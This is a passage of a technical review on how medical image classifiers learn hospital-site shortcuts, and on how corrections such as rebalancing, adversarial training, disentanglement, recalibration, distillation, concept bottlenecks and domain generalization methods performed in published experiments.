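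In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data of Zech and colleagues, an NIH image with pneumonia would get a weight of about 8.5, and a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia about 0.3. Images without pneumonia would keep weights near 1. Both hospitals would then have an effective pneumonia prevalence of about 10%, and no images would be discarded. But the network would train on the same 1,353 NIH pneumonia images again and again, and might memorise them.

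### When a second hospital's data do harm

Developers often create unequal prevalence themselves by pooling data from different hospitals. To test how pooling affects a detector, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on one or two of the four big public radiograph collections, for nine labels including pneumonia. This gave 108 comparisons between a network trained on one hospital's data and one trained on the same data plus a second hospital's.

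They measured accuracy separately for the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital and reported the lowest of the four accuracies. This worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons after they added training data from the second hospital, even though the two-hospital network had the advantage of training on data from both test hospitals.

Most of the losses are consistent with the model using a site shortcut. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients such a shortcut gets right (sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other) and fell for the rest. The harm tended to be greatest when the disease was much rarer at the added hospital. Worst-group accuracy mostly fell for pneumonia but nearly always rose for an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

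The networks' internal features separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training images. Another network, trained only to recognise an image's source, could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of the image.

Compton and colleagues then balanced each pair of hospitals by dropping healthy patients from the one with the lower prevalence. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt performance, the balanced network did better than the unbalanced one, but it also beat the network trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. When training sets were the same size, balanced two-hospital networks did worse than single-hospital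 ones in 16% of comparisons, so the loss of images explains only some of the failures.

Balancing can also fail when the same image feature indicates different things at different hospitals. Suppose a faint white patch usually means pneumonia on hospital A's radiographs and poor exposure on hospital B's. Even if pneumonia is equally common at both, the best guess about the patch still depends on which hospital took the image, so a network can improve its predictions by estimating the source.

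Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold, so these results may look worse than they would as AUCs. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16, so a typical network misclassified 84% of its worst group. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers a network's output scores overall, and a new threshold might recover part of the lost accuracy. The study tested networks only at the two hospitals being compared, so it doesn't show how a network trained on pooled data would do at a third. Pooling may have helped Zech and colleagues' network in Indiana.

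### Training against a site classifier

*Adversarial training* tries to remove the site from the network's internal representation. Two small classifiers use the same representation, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict the site. The layers that produce the representation are trained to minimise

L = L_diagnosis − λ · L_site

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets the strength of the correction. The site classifier, meanwhile, is trained to reduce its own error. A *gradient reversal layer* lets developers do both at once. It passes the representation on to the site classifier unchanged, but when the error signal travels back through the network, it flips the sign. A change that would have made the site easier to recognise becomes a change that makes it harder.

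The site classifier may have a high error because it was trained badly, even if the network still contains site information. A better check is to train a new site classifier on the frozen network, as Brown and colleagues did for age.

The method works less well as the link between site and diagnosis gets stronger. If the two match in 95% of training images, a representation that identifies the disease perfectly also identifies the site 95% of the time. The penalty then discourages the model from encoding signs of disease as well as markers and contrast.

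If they match in every image, both classifiers have the same labels to learn, so their best possible errors are equal and the objective becomes

L = (1 − λ) · L_diagnosis

No value of λ removes information about the site while keeping information about the disease. When λ is below 1, training is equivalent to ordinary training with a weaker error signal, so the network keeps the shortcut. When λ is above 1, the network learns features that make diagnosis impossible.

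A milder version penalises site information only among patients with the same diagnosis. This avoids removing disease information when the link between site and diagnosis is strong but incomplete. When confounding is complete, each diagnosis group comes from a single site, so the penalty has no effect.

### Splitting the representation in two

Developers can also give the site its own place in the network. They divide the representation z into two parts, predict the diagnosis from z₁ and the site from z₂, and penalise any dependence between the parts:

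L = ½ (L_diagnosis + L_site) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

This is called *disentanglement*. The final diagnosis uses only z₁. Three measures of dependence D are common.

*Distance correlation* looks at pairs of images. If pairs that lie far apart in z₁ also tend to lie far apart in z₂, the two parts share information. With dCov as the covariance of these distances,

D(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂))

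which is zero only if the parts are independent. *Mutual information* measures how much one part reveals about the other. It can't be calculated directly here, so developers train an additional network to estimate it, which takes time.

The third measure, *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares the distribution of values in z₁ with the distribution in z₂, so it can fail to penalize dependence between them. If both parts held the same numbers, their distributions would be identical and the penalty would be about zero, even though each part completely determined the other.

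All three penalties conflict with accuracy when site and diagnosis are linked in the training data, because two parts that predict their labels correctly must then also be linked. Rebalancing the data before applying the penalties removes that conflict.

### The methods compared as confounding grew

Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, adversarial training and the three kinds of disentanglement, each alone and then combined with rebalancing. They used three datasets with two yes-or-no labels each, a main task and a confounder:

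- Handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- CheXpert radiographs. As in the stress test described earlier, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was sex.
- Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina. The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail.

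The researchers selected training images so that the task label and the confounder matched in 95% of them. They trained each method five times on different folds. The table gives each method's average AUC on test images in which this link was reversed.

| Method | Digits | CheXpert | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
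| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement worked best, and one such combination, distance correlation with rebalancing, had the highest or joint-highest score on all three datasets. But on CheXpert, the only dataset with a natural medical confounder, it beat rebalancing alone by 0.01, while scores varied between folds by about 0.04. Its clear advantage was on the retinal scans, where the confounder was artificial. On CheXpert, adding adversarial training to rebalancing lowered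 the AUC from 0.84 to 0.72.

Mutual information did well even without rebalancing, so the conflict between accuracy and independence can't be the full explanation. But it was slow to train, taking 52 minutes on CheXpert, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 2 for rebalancing alone.

The researchers also checked how much information about the confounder remained in the part of the representation used for the main task. On CheXpert, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from it with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, compared with 50% for guessing. But on the digits, stroke style was still recognisable 84% of the time after rebalancing, slightly more than after ordinary training, and the reversed AUC still rose to 0.97, so erasing the information isn't always necessary.

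A further experiment varied the share of training images with the confounder that also had the main label, from 70% to 98%. On the digits, the corrections made little difference up to 85%, but at 98% the best ones raised the reversed AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

On CheXpert, adversarial training alone got worse above 90%, as one would expect if it was also removing information about the disease. With rebalancing, it stayed stable up to 98%. On the retinal scans, it was competitive at 95% but not at 98%, with or without rebalancing.

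All of these tests used rearranged images from the original collections, not images from a new hospital. The researchers also knew the one confounder to remove and had a label for it on every image. They point out that a network can switch to another shortcut when the first is removed, which their test could not detect.

### Fairness corrections at outside hospitals

A much larger experiment did test models on data from outside hospitals, although the shortcuts it studied were age, race and sex. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other radiograph collections. They compared ordinary training with rebalancing, two kinds of adversarial training, and two more general methods, including GroupDRO, which focuses on the group with the largest error.

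Their main measure was the *fairness gap*, the difference in the rate of missed disease between two groups of patients. For the label "no finding", they used the rate at which a network wrongly labeled sick patients healthy. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Several corrections nearly eliminated this gap on new MIMIC-CXR patients, with little or no loss of AUC.

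The improvement often did not carry over to outside data. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, networks with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but the fairness gaps were far less consistent. In five combinations, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on the outside data, and in three more the relationship was weak. A developer who chose the fairest network at the first hospital could have chosen one of the less fair networks for the second.

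Choosing the network whose representation revealed least about the patient's age, race or sex gave smaller outside fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest internal gap. Among the methods, adversarial training came closest to the fairest network available at each outside site. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, greatly overstate the certainty. There were only 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and trait, and p-values that small can arise only from treating 1,000 random resamples of them as independent observations.

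Adversarial training did well here but poorly on the CheXpert task of Müller and Berens. The strength of the link between the patient attribute and disease may explain the difference. MIMIC-CXR has its natural mix of patients, with many sick and many healthy people among both old and young, so a network can discard age and still recognise disease. The two studies also measured different things, equal error rates in one and AUC in the other.

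The result is only indirect evidence about site shortcuts. Every hospital has old and young patients, so a correction for age applies to the same groups everywhere. But a correction that makes a network treat Mount Sinai and NIH images alike may not help with images from a third hospital that resemble neither.

### Recalibrating each group's scores

A correction can also leave the network as it is and adjust only its outputs. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* starts from the observation that ordinary training fits each group's scores to that group's own prevalence. If pneumothorax is common among patients with a chest drain, everyone with a drain gets a higher score. The remedy is the earlier prevalence adjustment, applied to each group separately. If π_g is the prevalence in group g and π* is one reference prevalence for all groups,

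new odds = predicted odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, and the reference is 50%. A prediction of 75% for a patient with a drain then becomes 50%, and so does a prediction of 25% for a patient without one. Each patient had the average risk for their group, so their predictions differed only because of the drain.

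The researchers fitted an adjustment curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally. They tested it on CheXpert, using training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The table shows AUCs for two comparisons. In the first, only the sick patients have drains, so relying on drains gives the right answer. In the second, only the healthy patients have them, so relying on drains gives the wrong answer. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are foundation models that the researchers left unchanged, training only a small classifier on top.

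| Model | Drains help, before | Drains mislead, before | Drains help, after | Drains mislead, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The DenseNet had relied heavily on drains, but its scores still contained enough information about the disease to reach an AUC of 0.73 in both comparisons. For the two foundation models, the AUC was higher in the second comparison than in the first, which suggests that the adjustment overcorrected. The researchers also tried a training penalty that pushes sick patients with and without drains toward the same average score, and does the same for healthy patients. This gave the best balance for MedImageInsight, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89.

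Recalibration had the best overall score for the DenseNet, ahead of adversarial training at about 0.68. But the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.73 from 25 sick and 25 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.07, so a lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that recalibration is better. The images were also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers labelled drains automatically and kept only the tenth of images with the highest drain scores and the tenth with the lowest.

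These were rearranged internal tests, and the method is limited at a new site. An increasing adjustment curve only makes scores comparable between groups. It can't change the order of patients within a group, so it doesn't make the model better at finding a pneumothorax among patients who have no drain. If the groups are the training hospitals, no curve exists for patients at a new hospital. The method could still work for drains if someone or something reliably reports whether each new patient has one.

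Like resampling, this correction fails when site and disease are completely confounded. A group with only sick patients has a prevalence of 1, so the formula divides by zero. Developers need information from another source to separate site from disease in such data.

### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner data

One possible source is a small set of images without the shortcut. In *knowledge distillation*, developers first train a "teacher" network on the clean set, then train a "student" on the large biased set while penalising it for departing from the teacher's predictions. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, do this inside the network as well as at its output. They attach a small classifier to each of several layers and minimise

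L = L_diagnosis + Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities at layer i, αᵢ is that layer's weight, and KL measures how far apart the two predictions are.

The choice of layers to copy matters because different shortcuts appear at different depths. Noise spread over the whole image made a biased network overconfident from its earliest layers, while a small square made it overconfident only in later layers. On CheXpert images with shortcuts that no longer predicted the disease, the student's AUC was 0.61 to 0.68 when it copied only the teacher's final output, and 0.69 to 0.76 when it also copied five inner layers.

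The researchers added the shortcuts themselves: faint noise, a square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. In the hardest version, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in every training image. The teacher model learned from a separate 20% of the training images, without shortcuts. The researchers trained models to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert and tested them on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR images from a different hospital. They also trained models to recognise malignant growths on one collection of skin images and tested them on another, Fitzpatrick17k. The table gives the AUCs on the external test sets.

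| Training data and shortcut | Trained without shortcuts | Ordinary training with shortcut | Distillation with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, noise | 0.737 | 0.461 | 0.733 |
| CheXpert, fixed square | 0.737 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
| CheXpert, random square | 0.737 | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| Skin images, noise | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.727 |
| Skin images, fixed square | 0.677 | 0.557 | 0.697 |
| Skin images, random square | 0.677 | 0.556 | 0.666 |

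Distillation raised the AUC in every row, to about the level of networks trained without shortcuts. The radiograph results are more reliable because the outside skin test had only 138 images. Distillation didn't completely remove the shortcut's effect. On CheXpert images with noise, the network's sensitivity still differed by 0.38 depending on whether the noise agreed with the diagnosis, compared with 1.00 after ordinary training and 0.13 for a network trained on clean images.

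This method was tested at a new hospital, but the shortcuts were artificial. The clean images were CheXpert images without added noise or a square. For a real site shortcut, developers would need a set without confounding by site, like the Henry Ford radiographs. Developers with such a set could also use the teacher directly, so distillation is worthwhile only if the student outperforms the teacher.

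The researchers also chose when to stop training by using validation images in which the shortcut was equally common among sick and healthy patients. Developers who don't know about a shortcut wouldn't have such images. The one exception was an experiment on artificial brain scans, where the validation images had the same bias as the training images. Distillation still made sensitivity more even in that experiment, but not as much as training on unbiased scans did.

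### Predicting through named clinical concepts

Medical text is another source of outside information. A *concept bottleneck* model first estimates whether an image shows certain named findings, then makes its diagnosis from those estimates alone. In principle, a hospital marker can't affect the result because "letter in the corner" isn't on the list. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built such a model, called KnoBo, in four steps:

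1. A language model reads passages from medical articles and proposes 150 yes-or-no questions, for example whether the lungs show hazy patches.
2. A second language model answers each question for the MIMIC-CXR radiographs by reading their written reports.
3. For each question c, a simple classifier learns to estimate the answer g_c(x) from the image x.
4. The diagnosis is a weighted sum of these answers, Σ_c w_c · g_c(x).

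An additional penalty keeps the weights medically plausible. For one diagnosis and N questions, it is (1/N) Σ_c |tanh(w_c) − s_c|, where w_c is the weight for question c, and s_c is +1 if the language model labels the finding as making the diagnosis more likely and −1 if it labels the finding as making it less likely.

The researchers tested KnoBo under complete confounding. In one experiment, all the positive training images came from one of two collections, NIH and CheXpert, and all the negative ones came from the other. In another, the two sources were skin clinics in Barcelona and Vienna. The table gives accuracy on one test that kept the training link between source and label and on another that reversed it. Guessing would score 50% on both tests, while a model that used only the source would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

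| Model | NIH and CheXpert, same link | NIH and CheXpert, reversed | Skin clinics, same link | Skin clinics, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| Fixed network with a simple classifier | 99.6% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 27.1% |
| Network trained on the concepts, no bottleneck | 95.0% | 31.8% | 99.6% | 27.9% |
| KnoBo | 91.6% | 52.3% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

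KnoBo did far better than the other models on the reversed tests. The bottleneck itself contributed, since the network in the third row learned from the same concept labels and still did far worse. The skin result is impressive because no clinic contributed both sick and healthy patients to the final stage of training. But on the radiographs, 52.3% is hardly better than guessing, and the drop from 91.6% shows that the source still strongly influenced the diagnosis. The concept classifiers learned from images, so their outputs can vary with contrast or texture as well as with disease, and a weighted sum of 150 slightly biased outputs can still reveal the source.

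Both tests rearranged images from the two training sources, so they don't measure how KnoBo would do at a third hospital. KnoBo also loses some accuracy where there is no shortcut to avoid. On five skin collections split at random, it averaged 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the fully trained network. On five radiograph collections, it scored 73.1%, above the fully trained network's 70.2% and just below the 73.8% of the fixed network with a simple classifier. The researchers attribute the weaker skin results to having too little data for learning the concepts. They had no large set of skin images with written reports, so they used captions generated by another AI model.

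## Training methods built for unseen hospitals compared with ordinary training

*Domain generalization* methods use the differences between training hospitals as a guide to how a new hospital might differ. They have rarely beaten ordinary training on medical images by more than chance would explain, though they may help when a misleading correlation in the training data is very strong.

### The worst-hospital objective

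Let R_e(f) be the average error of model f at hospital e. If hospital e supplied n_e of the n training images, ordinary training (ERM) minimises

Σ_e (n_e / n) · R_e(f)

A large hospital therefore counts for more than a small one. Domain generalization has a different goal, the lowest possible error at the worst hospital:

min_f max_e R_e(f), over all hospitals, including those that supplied no data

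Nobody can calculate this maximum, so each algorithm replaces it with something developers can measure at the training hospitals.

*GroupDRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest error among the training hospitals only. It gives each hospital a weight and raises the weights of those with high errors during training. A small, difficult hospital that barely affects the result under ERM can therefore dominate it under GroupDRO. This is a drawback if the hospital's error is high because its labels are wrong.

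*V-REx* (variance risk extrapolation) keeps the average error over the m training hospitals but adds a penalty for unequal errors:

(1/m) Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Suppose one model has errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three equally large hospitals, and another has 0.45 at each. The first scores better under ERM because its average error is lower (0.40 against 0.45), while the second scores better under GroupDRO because its worst error is lower (0.45 against 0.60). The second also scores better under V-REx if β, the weight on the variance penalty, is above about 1.9.

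*IRM* (invariant risk minimization) looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is the best one at every hospital. That condition is hard to impose exactly, so the usual version multiplies the network's score Φ(x) by a number w and minimises

Σ_e [R_e(w · Φ) + λ · (∂R_e(w · Φ)/∂w)²], at w = 1

The derivative is zero at a hospital if neither stretching nor shrinking the scores would reduce the error there. ERM makes only the weighted average of these derivatives zero, so scores that are too extreme at one hospital can offset scores that are too cautious at another.

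*CORAL* (correlation alignment) compares features instead of errors. If μ_e is the average of the network's features at hospital e and C_e is their covariance matrix, it adds a penalty for each pair of hospitals:

λ · (‖μ_e − μ_e′‖² + ‖C_e − C_e′‖²)

ERM has no such term, so the features can differ between hospitals as much as they like.

### Why a site shortcut can escape the penalty

Three of these methods, GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx, can leave a site shortcut in place. Suppose a network recognises each training hospital perfectly and adjusts its scores to the disease prevalence there. This lowers the error at every training hospital, so it improves GroupDRO's objective. The scores are well calibrated at each hospital, so IRM's penalty is zero. V-REx penalises the shortcut only if it makes the errors more unequal between hospitals. These methods are better suited to a cue that appears at every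 hospital but predicts the disease more strongly at some than at others.

CORAL penalises features that identify the hospital, but like adversarial training, it also penalises features that detect disease when prevalence differs between hospitals. In the benchmark described below, 7.4% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 2.5% of the CheXpert images had a pneumonia label, so even a feature that detected pneumonia perfectly would have different averages in the two collections.

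### DomainBed and equal tuning

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave equal tuning to ERM and eight domain generalization methods, including GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL but not V-REx. Their test platform, DomainBed, contained seven collections of photographs, drawings and handwritten digits. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any rule they used to choose settings.

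The rule for choosing settings made a large difference on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. When the researchers chose settings on the test domain, invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training (ERM) reached 58.5%. When they chose settings on the training domains, IRM reached 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on information from the test domain, which developers would not have for a new hospital.

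ERM also beat the best published results on four of the collections, probably because the researchers used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier methods may have looked better than ERM only because their developers compared them with a weaker version of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether recognising cartoons after training on photographs was a realistic task, and suggested images from different hospitals as an alternative.

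### Radiographs from a held-out Spanish hospital

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues ran such a test in 2021. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on 249,995 images from MIMIC-CXR and 191,229 from CheXpert, then tested them on 99,934 from PadChest. They chose PadChest because it was the only collection from outside the United States and earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to. They used a fourth collection, the NIH images (called ChestX-ray8 in the study), only to choose settings.

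The researchers tried ten random settings for ERM and seven other methods, kept the best and repeated the procedure five times. They chose settings in two ways, using either new patients from the two training hospitals or the NIH images. The table gives average AUCs on PadChest, including those of a reference model trained on PadChest.

| Method | Pneumonia, settings chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, settings chosen on NIH | Eight findings, settings chosen on training hospitals | Eight findings, settings chosen on NIH |
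|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| GroupDRO | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.856 | 0.860 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| V-REx | 0.719 | 0.712 | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Trained on PadChest | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

CORAL did best on pneumonia. With settings chosen on the training hospitals, it closed about a third of the gap between ERM and the reference model. But ERM's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.053 between repeats, so CORAL's lead of 0.038 is only about 1.6 standard errors, and it was the largest lead among seven methods. CORAL's results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.007, which could be useful in itself. Two methods not in the table, IGA and MLDG, did far worse than ERM, with pneumonia AUCs of 0.639 and 0.600.

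On the eight findings, no method beat ERM when the researchers chose settings on the training hospitals. When they chose them on the NIH images instead, GroupDRO beat ERM by about two standard errors, mainly because ERM's AUC fell by 0.017. GroupDRO's AUC of 0.860 was still slightly below the 0.862 that ERM reached with settings chosen on the training hospitals. Choosing settings on an extra hospital therefore did not help ERM here, perhaps because the NIH images are a poor guide to PadChest.

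The reference model did better than every transferred model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough labelled images could train its own model, but it would learn the hospital's own shortcuts. Adding the other three collections to the PadChest training data lowered the pneumonia AUC from 0.841 to 0.812 but raised the average for the eight findings from 0.894 to 0.900.

### Making the misleading link stronger

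The same researchers then removed cases to link pneumonia with sex. In the altered data, 20% of men and 2% of women had pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 10% of men and 3% of women in CheXpert. In PadChest, the rate was 5% for both sexes.

With settings chosen on the training hospitals, the AUC on PadChest was 0.640 for ERM, 0.653 for CORAL, 0.648 for GroupDRO, 0.640 for V-REx and 0.605 for IRM. A model trained on the altered PadChest data reached 0.840. With settings chosen on the NIH images instead, where the link was weaker (7% and 4%), V-REx rose to 0.682 and ERM fell to 0.624. V-REx's lead over ERM is a little over two standard errors, but it is again the best of seven results. Few models had a smaller difference in sensitivity between men and women than ERM, and those that did were less accurate overall.

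They tested a much stronger link on intensive care records, using models that predicted death in hospital. They added a yes-or-no variable that matched the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the three training regions but only 10% in the test region. Ordinary training (ERM) had an AUC of 0.879 without the variable and 0.305 with it. The best method reached 0.400 with the variable, still worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the variable matched the outcome for only 60% to 80% of training patients, ERM had an AUC of 0.694 and the best method 0.726.

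Choosing settings on a validation group of other patients, for whom the added variable was useless, helped far more than changing the algorithm. With the strongest link, using this group raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678. IRM scored highest at 0.733, but its lead over ERM could be chance. Developers rarely have such a group, but an additional hospital may come close to one if the shortcut fails there.

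The penalties can also make models worse. In the unaltered intensive care data, ordinary models trained elsewhere already did as well in the test region as models trained there, and strengthening the penalties only lowered AUC.

### The first results on Camelyon17-WILDS

Koh and colleagues trained models on Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour-patch benchmark, using 302,436 patches from three hospitals. They chose settings using 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital and tested the models on 85,054 from a fifth.

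They trained each method ten times, starting from scratch. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Method | New patches from training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% (5.2) | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| GroupDRO | 93.7% (5.2) | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
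| CORAL | 95.4% (3.6) | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

ERM came last at the validation hospital and first at the test hospital. A developer who picked CORAL for its validation score would have scored about 11 points lower at the test hospital than with ERM. CORAL's lead of 1.3 points at the validation hospital was small enough to be chance, but its deficit at the test hospital was more than three standard errors. A single validation hospital was therefore not enough to choose between the methods.

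The researchers also used the validation hospital to choose the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. For both methods, they chose the weakest penalty they tried, which was the closest to ordinary training. Even weaker penalties might have performed better.

Tumour is equally common at every hospital in this benchmark, so its results provide little evidence about site shortcuts. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also describes the link between hospital and label in these data as weak. Changing the stain colours during training addresses the unfamiliar staining more directly.

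### What two or three hospitals can reveal

All these methods compare the training hospitals with one another, so with only two hospitals there is a single comparison. V-REx's penalty is then a quarter of the squared difference between the two hospitals' errors. A network with millions of parameters can make those errors equal in many ways while still using a shortcut.

Unstable cues can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose marker style has a covariance with pneumonia of 0.04 at hospital A and 0.01 at hospital B, while contrast has covariances of 0.01 and 0.04. Each cue's covariance differs between the hospitals, but their sum has a covariance of 0.05 at both. At hospital C, where the covariances are −0.03 and 0.01, the sum has a covariance of −0.02, so its association with pneumonia is reversed. If there are at least as many cues as training hospitals, some combination of the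 cues has the same covariance with the diagnosis at every training hospital.

A cue that works equally well at every training hospital is even harder to detect. If both training hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, comparing the hospitals can't show that the scanner isn't a sign of disease. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that IRM fails unless the training sites cover the range of possible sites, but nobody knows how many hospitals that would take.

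Defenders of these methods can therefore argue that the benchmarks had too few sites, or sites that were too similar. One of the intensive care experiments supports this argument. The researchers added outcome-linked noise to each patient's recorded weight. When they doubled how much this link differed between training regions, the AUC of ERM rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and the AUC of RVP, a method closely related to V-REx, rose from 0.418 to 0.655.

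But training on more sites doesn't guarantee that these methods will beat ordinary training (ERM). The WILDS microscope images of cells include 33 laboratory batches for training. On new batches, accuracy was 29.9% for ERM, 28.4% for CORAL, 23.0% for GroupDRO and 8.2% for IRM. The batches contained different types of cell, which may have made it harder for methods that treat every batch alike. On wildlife photographs from more than 200 training cameras, CORAL did slightly better than ERM (F1 of 32.8 against 31.0 out of 100), but IRM and GroupDRO did much worse.

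The evidence for these methods is stronger when the misleading link is strong and the test groups already appear in training. On a version of Colored MNIST, Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of colour and label. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 0%, while GroupDRO, CORAL, V-REx and IRM scored between 68.6% and 70.3%. Reweighting, which only gives rare combinations more weight, scored 66.0%, so most of the gain didn't need a special penalty. On bird photographs whose backgrounds predicted the type of bird, GroupDRO scored 90.6%, reweighting 88.0%, IRM 75.6% and V-REx 73.6%.

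### A new method and a pretrained network

Newer methods report larger gains on medical images. Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which mostly affects contrast and texture, and a phase, which determines where edges fall. For each training image, PhaseAT does the following:

1. It separates brightness from colour and applies the Fourier transform to the brightness, giving |X| · e^(jφ), where |X| holds the amplitudes and φ the phases.
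2. It changes the phases to φ + δ, where no shift is larger than a fixed limit, and adjusts δ in five steps to make the network's error as large as possible. The amplitudes stay the same.
3. It converts the result back into an image and trains the network on the original and the altered image with equal weight.

The researchers tested PhaseAT on Camelyon17 by holding out each of the five hospitals in turn. With a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training (ERM). Three other recent methods averaged about 80% to 82%. On four collections of retinal photographs, PhaseAT raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 58.1%.

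PhaseAT's gain over ordinary training (ERM) shrank to 1 point when the network had already been trained on ordinary photographs. PhaseAT then averaged 91.7% on Camelyon17 and ERM averaged 90.7%. This pretraining improved ERM by about 13 points, more than PhaseAT added without it. The difference between the two methods also varied by hospital, with PhaseAT 6.2 points better than ERM at one held-out hospital and 5.7 points worse at another.

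Sharshar and colleagues acknowledge that carefully tuned baselines are often surprisingly strong, but they don't report a search over ERM's settings. Some of their ERM results are very low. When trained at one of the five hospitals, ERM networks averaged 52.1% at the other four, barely better than guessing, while PhaseAT averaged 74.3%. The gap could come from a real weakness of ordinary training or from poorly chosen settings.

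It is also unclear why the method works. The researchers want networks to rely less on hospital-specific texture, yet PhaseAT alters structure and leaves the amplitudes unchanged. Altering only the amplitudes gave no gain over ERM, and random phase shifts accounted for about half the improvement. When the method did not concentrate its changes on the frequencies that most affect the error, accuracy fell to 56.5%, far below ERM. The researchers have not yet tested PhaseAT on greyscale images such as radiographs.

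### Comparisons that tuned every method

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. None of their tasks is medical. They trained 7,402 networks and tried each method with its default settings and ten random configurations.

The best specialised method judged whether speakers sounded positive or negative with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for ERM. Four of the other seven specialised methods did worse than ERM. On motor faults, the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, a larger gain than the marginal one the researchers describe overall. That was the only task without any pretrained networks, so the result fits the pattern in the PhaseAT experiments, although the tasks also differ in many other ways. No method was best on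 every task, and the one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

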